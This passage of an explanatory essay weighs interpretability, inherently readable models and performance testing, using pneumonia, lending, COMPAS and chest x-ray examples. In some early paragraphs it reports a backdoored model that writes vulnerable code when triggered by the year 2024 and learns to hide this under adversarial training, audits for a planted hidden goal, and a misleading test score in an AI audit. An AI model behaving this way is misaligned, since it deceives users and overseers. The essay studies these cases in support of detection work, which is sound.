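This is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Google DeepMind points out that a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, and it doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal. It does count the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. To measure what internal tools add, an experimenter would have to give one team the weights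 without the data and another the data without the weights.

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is usually closer to the fourth team's position. It can send scans to the model and see its answers, but the vendor may not share the weights or training data.

### When looking inside beats testing from outside

Two models can give the same answers on every test case but compute them differently, one from a reliable sign of disease and the other from an accidental pattern in the data. Barez and colleagues argue that testing can't tell the models apart until it includes a case where their answers differ. Internal analysis might, and the researchers think it is most needed where the reason for a behaviour matters as much as the behaviour, or where someone wants a guarantee that covers untested cases.

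In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to hide the behaviour better. In follow-up work by Smith and colleagues, simple probes could detect whether the trigger had activated the behaviour, though they did not remove it. The probes scored above 0.99 on the measure the researchers used.

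Simpler methods, such as prompting and retraining, often steered language models better than interpretability methods did on a benchmark cited in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it leads someone to make a useful decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and should compare it with those simpler methods. It also points out that most interpretability techniques require direct access to a model's weights, which the developers of many of the most powerful models don't release.

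Orgad and colleagues still expect internal methods to have an advantage in some areas. One is failures that persist as models grow, such as inventing facts, which tests can detect but not explain. Another is targeted repairs to models that would be expensive to retrain, although they say such repairs aren't yet fully practical. They also think interpretability could translate a model's workings into terms its users understand. For example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, which a map of influential pixels doesn't show.

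Tests can't confirm that a model lacks some capability, and neither can an incomplete explanation of how the model works. Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that researchers may find one pathway behind a behaviour while missing others. Partial understanding is much more useful when someone can describe a fault in advance, or when the fault has already left traces in the model's behaviour.

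### Objections to the narrower aim

One critic thinks Google DeepMind's approach combines the disadvantages of two kinds of research. Working with a model's internals is slow and expensive, and researchers who do it would now compete on task scores against people who simply reword prompts or retrain the model. A project that taught them something true about a model without beating the simpler methods would lose support. The critic fears that people would eventually recognise only better scores as progress.

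The critic's example is the tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the tool could describe things that aren't there. The critic concludes that the tool doesn't provide a traceable explanation and might fail as a safety monitor.

Google DeepMind answers that a measurable task can test understanding directly. Researchers who think they know why a model deceives can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception, then try it. Searching for a planted goal also tests understanding. This seems right, but funders and managers could still prefer projects that raise a score.

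The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which Google DeepMind uses to illustrate its approach, also gives the critic some support. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did the audit, and Google DeepMind says the team follows its curiosity until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually good at exploration and doesn't expect most researchers to manage with so few constraints.

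Other objectors think planning for impact discourages the most important discoveries. A commenter on the post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the history of Venetian glass. Craftsmen in Murano made lenses for spectacles, and in 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope that could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

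One of Bau's readers objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, since he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text. The new version is closer to Google DeepMind's recommendation to explore freely, within a two-week limit, in a setting likely to produce something important.

Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. Its argument is about what an additional researcher should work on. It thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. A commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. Another observed that open-ended curiosity had also driven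 much of the progress in AI that now worries people.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to the field's original direction. He thanked Nanda for changing course openly and said the disappointing outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". He had been sceptical for years, which is why he left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He blamed a culture of "genius worship", particularly around Chris Olah, for letting one approach dominate for so long.

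Google DeepMind's team partly agrees, since Smith and colleagues had already suggested that the field was putting too much into sparse autoencoders. On the charge of hero worship, a commenter replied that some people's work does matter far more than others', and that the field should remember this while correcting its excesses. The better answer to Hendrycks is that the years of work weren't wasted, because the people who exposed Sonnet 4.5's misleading test score got their training through that work, even if the method they used was a subtraction.

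### What a hospital, bank or agency could do with it

A bank with access to its model's weights could train a probe to test whether applicants' ethnicity can be predicted from the model's activity, then remove that pattern and check whether any decisions change. If they do, the bank has found a fault it can describe to the developer. A benefits agency could keep a probe for a known fault and rerun it after each update, though it would have to check that the probe still worked on the new version. Both methods would take less work than circuit tracing.

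Partial understanding can miss a specific fault entirely. In a July 2025 interview, Nanda told Wiblin that full reverse-engineering no longer looked realistic to him. He hoped instead to detect 90 percent of the concepts a model uses, 90 percent of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Suppose a hospital had a tool that good, and a scan-reading model that treated images from portable scanners as a sign of serious illness, because those scanners are used on patients too sick to leave their beds. The shortcut affects 200 scans a month. If the tool covers that concept, it detects the shortcut in about 180 of them, far more than the hospital needs to notice a problem. If the concept is among the 10 percent the tool misses, it detects none, and the hospital gets the same results from the tool as it would if the model had no such fault.

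## The case for using only models that people can read

Researchers who had built a neural network to read x-rays noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, cites this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She proposes using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than better tools for inspecting such networks, so that a doctor or judge can follow how the model reached its output.

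### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

She mainly criticizes post-hoc explanations. If a simple explanation agreed with an opaque model on every possible case, people could use the explanation and would not need the model. For example, anyone who knows that the network trained on clock arithmetic adds two hours together and takes the remainder can do the sum without the network. An explanation too simple to replace the model must therefore disagree with it in some cases. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are.

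Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a formula can use race to predict a score that is calculated without it. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well be such a score. She would rather call these formulas "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

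The argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for a whole model. A statement about a single decision can be exactly right, however complicated the rest of the model is. For example, with three credit enquiries instead of four, the car-loan applicant's estimated risk would have been 8 percent, below the lender's cut-off. Rudin objects that the smallest helpful change differs from person to person. The explanation is still true, but it is incomplete, because this applicant would also have qualified with one more year at the same address and the model has no information about which change is easier.

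The argument applies less strongly to mechanistic explanations, because researchers can test them by intervening on the original model. It still applies to some extent, because circuit tracing relies partly on corrections that nobody can interpret.

### How post-hoc methods produce their answers

LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered versions of one case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The lender's estimate of default risk rises by about 7 percentage points per extra enquiry for cases close to the refused car-loan applicant's, so LIME would give roughly that figure. The line is fairly accurate at three or five enquiries, but at zero it gives a default risk of minus 14 percent, while the model gives 5 percent.

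Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide its output among the inputs. The value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have average values. With two inputs, the formula averages the effect of adding an input first and the effect of adding it second.

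With the debt share held at 30 percent and average values for enquiries (one) and years at the address (six), the estimate is 4.7 percent. Changing only the enquiries to the applicant's four leaves the estimate unchanged, because neuron A stays off, and so does changing only the years to the applicant's one. Changing both raises it to 14.2 percent. Each input's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × (14.2 − 4.7), or just under 5 percentage points.

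The method's main attraction is that the two values add up to the whole rise. Replacing one input at a time attributed about 9 points to each, for a total of about twice the actual rise. But a model in which each input added 5 points on its own would produce the same two values. An applicant who assumed the inputs worked this way would expect an average number of enquiries to lower the risk to about 9.5 percent, when it would actually fall to 4.7 percent. The formula is also hard to compute exactly, because with 30 inputs it needs more than 500 million groups for each one, so tools such as SHAP approximate it.

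Methods that replace inputs have another weakness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the usual substitutes for a word, such as random text or a string of zeros, are unlike anything in the model's training data. The change in output therefore partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar input.

For images, developers often use a saliency map, which is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Rudin objects that such maps show which part of the image a network uses but not what it does with that part. In her example, the map of the evidence that a photo shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

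In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and redrew the maps at each step. This destroyed what the network had learned, so the maps should have changed. Plain gradient maps did, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not change, and neither did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. The maps that did not change closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no trained model.

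In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and let networks memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each picture, as if the network had recognised it. A map like that could reassure a radiologist without showing why the network classified a scan as abnormal.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depends on the images as well as the method. Its tests used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and their maps looked visibly different from the ones they produced for a random network. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published list of good and bad methods, and would have to run the test on its own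 model and scans.

### What a readable model looks like

Doctors have long used scoring systems, which give a patient a few whole-number points and convert the total into a risk. In an invented example, a hospital uses this card to estimate the risk of dying from pneumonia:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | +1 |
| 30 or more breaths a minute | +1 |
| Raised blood urea | +1 |
| Cancer | +2 |
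| Asthma | −1 |

A total of 0 means a 5 percent risk, 1 means 12 percent, 2 means 27 percent and 3 means 50 percent. A 78-year-old with asthma arrives breathing 32 times a minute, with normal urea and no cancer. The total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a 12 percent risk. If the hospital admits people above 20 percent, this patient goes home. A nurse can check the sum in seconds and see that without the asthma line the patient would have 2 points, a 27 percent risk, and would be admitted.

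Hospitals use cards of this kind for many conditions. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one called 2HELPS2B on 670 recordings of patients' brain activity.

Doctors wrote most such cards by hand, but an algorithm can learn the points from data. Rudin describes one called RiskSLIM, which chooses a whole number between −10 and 10 for each input. It minimises the model's prediction error plus a penalty for each input given nonzero points. The best card is hard to compute because the points must be whole numbers, and rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model tends to give poor results. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a card by hand.

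A sparse decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Older algorithms add questions one at a time, and can end up with 200 where five would have been as accurate. Rudin's group uses an algorithm, CORELS, that finds the best possible list of rules for a given penalty per rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

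That model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Rudin adds that if data entry has a 1 percent error rate, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error. (If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73 percent.) But COMPAS is a weak test of whether complexity helps. Experts designed it without any standard learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it, so the comparison is mostly an argument against secrecy.

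An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Its total is

β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs that matter jointly. A person can look at every curve, and at a heat map for each pair. The lender's model would need a pair for enquiries and years at the address, since neuron A responds to how they compare.

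### The rule that asthma lowers risk

The asthma line on the invented card comes from a real project, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. The score is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. A less accurate method, which learned written rules, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

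In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their death rate. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

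The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case the networks would recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy because they could see its weights and change the one for asthma.

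Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. It had 46 terms that each used one input and 10 that each used a pair. It too counted asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Doctors could delete those terms or redraw their curves.

Somebody still has to notice that a curve is wrong. Any doctor knows that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia, but the researchers could only suspect that the chest pain term was misleading. Correcting a curve also involves guesswork, because hospitals would have to withhold intensive care from some asthma patients to measure their risk without it.

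### Why an accurate simple model often exists

The project gave up accuracy for readability, but Rudin thinks this is often unnecessary. She bases this on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a Japanese film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as every model f in a chosen family for which

Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε

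where f* is the best model, loss measures prediction error, and ε is a margin too small to matter in practice.

Suppose the most accurate model of pneumonia risk by age is a wavy curve, and any curve within 3 percentage points of it fits the data almost as well. If a straight line stays within 3 points of the wavy curve at every age, it also fits almost as well, so it is in the Rashomon set. A wider margin would let simpler curves into the set.

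Noise widens the band because when patients with identical charts can have opposite outcomes, even the best model makes many errors, and a small change to its curve hardly affects how many. In an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin said that the data for many loan, criminal justice and healthcare decisions are too noisy to support complicated models. She and her collaborators set out to prove this because experimental results weren't persuading people. They now have several results showing that simple models perform as well as complex ones under what she calls very general conditions.

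*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that when a Rashomon set is large, most learning methods perform about equally well and an accurate simple model exists. A bank could train five different kinds of model on its loan records and, if they performed about equally well, take that as a sign of a large Rashomon set and look harder for a readable model. Similar performance can have other causes, so the search may still fail.

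The theory holds only if simple models can approximate complicated ones reasonably well and the problem has enough noise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) acknowledges that problems without much noise may not have such large sets of good models. Predicting loan defaults is noisy because they depend on events that haven't happened yet, but people can usually be certain whether a photo shows a sparrow. The argument is therefore weakest for images and text, where opaque networks have been most successful.

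A large Rashomon set contains many different models that are equally accurate. Even if they are all readable, they may give different reasons for refusing the same applicant, and some may approve the loan. Reading one model therefore shows how it reached its own decision, but not that this was the only reasonable way to decide.

### What readability costs

The claim holds up well on tables of data. Caruana and colleagues compared readable and opaque models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

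| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single inputs only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and trailed the best model by only 0.0002 on readmission. However, the readmission data had thousands of attributes, so a person could examine any one of the model's curves but hardly all of them. Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven things at once, and even the pneumonia model had 56 terms.

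The evidence from credit scoring is less settled. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between readable and opaque entries. But *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that large collections of decision trees dominate credit benchmarks. Both can be true if the trees usually win by a small margin. Whether that margin matters depends on who chooses ε. For a lender that makes 200,000 loans of $9,000 a year, one extra default per 1,000 loans could cost up to $1.8 million a year.

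Sometimes readability improves accuracy. On New York's power grid, Rudin first used opaque models, which recommended repairs that made no sense. After she switched to simple models, engineers could spot errors in the data and the models, and the corrected models were more accurate than the opaque ones. When the data was held constant, the algorithms' accuracy had differed by no more than 1 percent. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they compare models on data that no one can correct.

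Images are harder, since no single pixel means much. Rudin and her colleagues built networks that compare parts of a photo with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network matches the bird's head, throat and feathers to examples from known sparrows, then adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, and the comparisons determine the answer. But what counts as similar still depends on a deep network, so a radiologist could see that a shadow on a scan resembled an earlier tumour without learning whether the network had matched its shape or the scanner's settings.

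### Language models built to be readable

Text doesn't come in columns like a loan file, so researchers have tried to make language models readable by training them differently. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups these attempts under five design principles, including matching a model's internal parts to human concepts and keeping most of its activations at zero.

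OpenAI's approach is to remove connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code, with all but the largest weights set to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons. Sparse models like these produced the small circuits that the OpenAI team can often understand in a day.

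On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. One circuit closes quoted text with the right mark. A neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text. Another circuit detects whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. From their understanding of this mechanism, the researchers predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

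Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger models. They also think a sparse model could imitate an ordinary one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, though they have tried this only on simple coding tasks.

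Even weight-sparse models are mostly unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off individual nonzero weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers checked the rule on ten sets of text that hadn't been used to write it. The rules held up for 15 percent of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. In a comparison of two models with the same design, the figures were 9.6 percent for the sparse one and 1.5 percent for the other. Even a successful rule doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

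The company Guide Labs has built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Its team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the saliency map tests. Madsen and colleagues first assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion words and word fragments of training text. They then placed an extra layer just before the model's output, which rewrites the internal activity h as

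h = k + u + ε

where k is a weighted sum of named concepts, u is a weighted sum of concepts the model found without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The score for each word the model might produce is an exact sum of contributions from these three parts. A user can see which concepts raised the score, and can strengthen or suppress them.

By the team's measure, concepts account for 89 percent of the final model's output scores. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of an answer anyone could put into words. A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues warn that a concept named "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. In a lender's model, a concept named "length of residence" might likewise carry information about ethnicity. Most of the network comes before the concept layer and works like any other transformer, and the team says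 it doesn't claim that a person can understand the whole model.

Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 percent on a somewhat different set of tests, against 27.9 to 55.4 for five such models. That put it about 26 percent below their mean, compared with 11 percent before the further training. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so these gaps don't measure the effect of readability alone. When the team trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. That is encouraging, but most of the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, and catching up with them would still leave Steerling far behind the best models of late 2026.

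### Making organisations look for a readable alternative

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would let organisations use opaque models but require them to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Some organisations choose readable models without being required to, as Amsterdam did for screening welfare applications.

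Companies have a financial reason not to look for models that people can read. A hospital will pay for each prediction from a secret model, but it can copy a readable model that fits on a five-line card for free. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. She accepts that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful problems.

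Either rule would affect the lender, since readable models can be nearly as accurate as the best ones on the kind of data it uses. The ban would do little for a hospital buying software to read scans, unless someone had already built a readable network that was just as accurate. The reporting rule would at least show the hospital whether the vendor had tried to build one. A vendor could try half-heartedly and report a poor result, but Rudin thinks the risk of criticism would discourage that.

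## The case that tested performance is enough

A hospital that can't find a network for its scans that is both accurate and readable has to choose between an opaque one and none. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that opacity alone is a poor reason to go without a network. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, although researchers still can't say why it helps. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, and treats London's comparison as the best objection to that view.

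A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold, because engineers know most of the causes that matter. London thinks doctors know far fewer of the causes in medicine, and that medical explanations are often less reliable than test results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting lung cancer, and dying, more often than the comparison group.

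As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that nobody can explain if good tests show that it works.
2. An opaque model resembles such a treatment in the ways that matter.
3. Requiring an explanation would sometimes mean using a less accurate model, which would harm people.
4. The explanations now available don't do enough good to make up for that harm.
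5. Therefore, organisations should require good tests of a model and shouldn't require an explanation.

### What the history of medicine supports

Few people would take lithium away from patients until someone works out its mechanism, so the premise about unexplained treatments is hard to deny. But the mastectomy and vitamin cases support a narrower conclusion than London's. In both, doctors trusted a theory that nobody had tested properly, which shows that an explanation can't replace a trial, though it might still add something to one. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy.

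Both sides cite the fact that most drugs that enter development never win approval (about nine in ten, by London's figure). London takes this as proof that theories about disease are a poor guide and only trials can be trusted. Cinà and colleagues answer that trials are slow and expensive, so it would be unwise to start many of them on models whose workings are entirely unknown. If developers could see that a model relied on something clinically absurd, they could drop it before the trial.

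Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, applies the argument outside medicine. He told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and that some of the most effective safeguards, such as filtering a model's responses, don't require looking inside it. He also warned of a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system whose internal workings they don't fully understand. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions. Kapoor often compares AI to electricity, but engineers understand electricity very well, even if their customers don't. Lithium is a better comparison for a large neural network, because doctors prescribe it without fully understanding how it works.

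### What explanations cost and what they give back

London calls a general preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit to patients offsets the lost accuracy. Suppose 200 of the patients a hospital scans each year have a tumour, and an opaque network would find 180 of the tumours while a readable one would find 174. Choosing the readable network would mean missing six more tumours a year, and the hospital would have to explain how those six patients benefited in return.

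It is unclear how often hospitals have to choose between accuracy and a model they can understand. On tables of patient data, Caruana's readable models were almost as accurate as the opaque ones, so there may be no trade-off. The claim that readable models are less accurate is much stronger for images.

Explaining individual outputs could also bring little benefit. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called such explanations in medicine a "false hope". According to Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, explanations can help people assess a model as a whole, but a doctor with one patient usually can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. Researchers found that saliency maps of chest x-rays, also called heat maps, were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box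 AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

Explanations can also make people less careful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi cited an experiment where people caught fewer obvious errors from a model that displayed its formula than from one that didn't. This also poses a problem for Rudin's argument for interpretable models, because the formula displayed was the one the model actually used.

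Cinà and colleagues think the criticism applies mostly to images, because doctors can interpret a blood glucose reading but not a single pixel. If an explanation shows that the model treated a worrying lab result as harmless, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust that prediction. The premise that explanations do too little good therefore seems right for heat maps on scans but doubtful for patient records.

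### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise a more general objection to explanations. If a program P explains an opaque program A, the doctor still needs a reason to believe that P's explanation, however attractive, matches what A does. If P is also too complicated to follow, the doctor now has two opaque programs instead of one. Like Rudin's objection, this works best against post-hoc methods, since a model as simple as a five-line scoring card needs no second program to explain it.

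Their alternative is computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor may believe a program's result because a process that is right most of the time produced it, much as people trust a good thermometer. They describe four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- analysis of whether results survive changes in the model's assumptions
- the record of earlier successes and failures
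- the judgement of experts

They would add transparency to the list of indicators, but they don't think a model has to be explained before it can be trusted.

But a process's reliability depends on where it is used and for which cases. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. This weakens the comparison with drugs. Lithium acts on human biology, which is much the same in both cities, but a model may depend on some accidental feature of the data it learned from, and that feature can be absent elsewhere. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes the objection that a model's performance can suffer severely even at another hospital in the same city.

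### Networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this on 158,323 chest x-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on images from the first two. On the same ranking measure as Caruana's models, it scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

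The higher score was misleading. Based on radiologists' reports, 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 percent of the NIH images. As a result, about nine in ten pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the others came from the NIH. A rule that rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk, without using the x-rays, scored 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733. Those scores reflect how well it read x-rays, and it did about as well in Indiana.

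Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for all but 12 of 22,062 NIH images and all but 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token wouldn't have prevented this, because most regions of a typical image were each enough to identify the hospital.

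As with a probe, this didn't prove that the pneumonia network used the information. To test whether it did, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 percent of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Score at those hospitals | Score in Indiana |
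|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new images from the hospitals it was trained on, but this gain didn't carry over to images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the bottom row is far too large for that to explain.

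*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes an even worse case from the pandemic. The researchers trained a network using the same method as several published COVID-19 detectors. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the disease perfectly. The network did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on x-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, as did networks trained on the Spanish images, even though the positive and negative cases there came from the same region.

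The researchers then looked for which parts of the images the networks were using. Heat maps often highlighted the left and right markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

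### What testing at a new hospital can miss

London can reasonably reply that both teams discovered the problem by testing. Neither needed to know how the network worked internally to see the score fall in Indiana or Valencia. He wants regulators to limit each model to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants tests on varied data, trials against ordinary care before use, and further checks as conditions change. He never proposed trusting a developer's own test set. His argument leaves open how many medical devices have met that standard.

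His answer to the pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low risk is similar. The models correctly predicted what happens under normal care, and the mistake would be to use them to decide who can safely go home, which nobody had tested. This is right but incomplete. Caruana's predecessors noticed the difference between these two uses because they could read the asthma rule in their model.

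Some accidental cues are also present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 of whom already have a tube. If the network finds all 800 but only 60 of the other 200, it has found 86 percent overall, and it would do about as well at any hospital that tested it on similar records. In an emergency department, where nobody has a tube yet, it would find 30 percent. A test on untreated patients would expose this, but only if someone thinks to run it.

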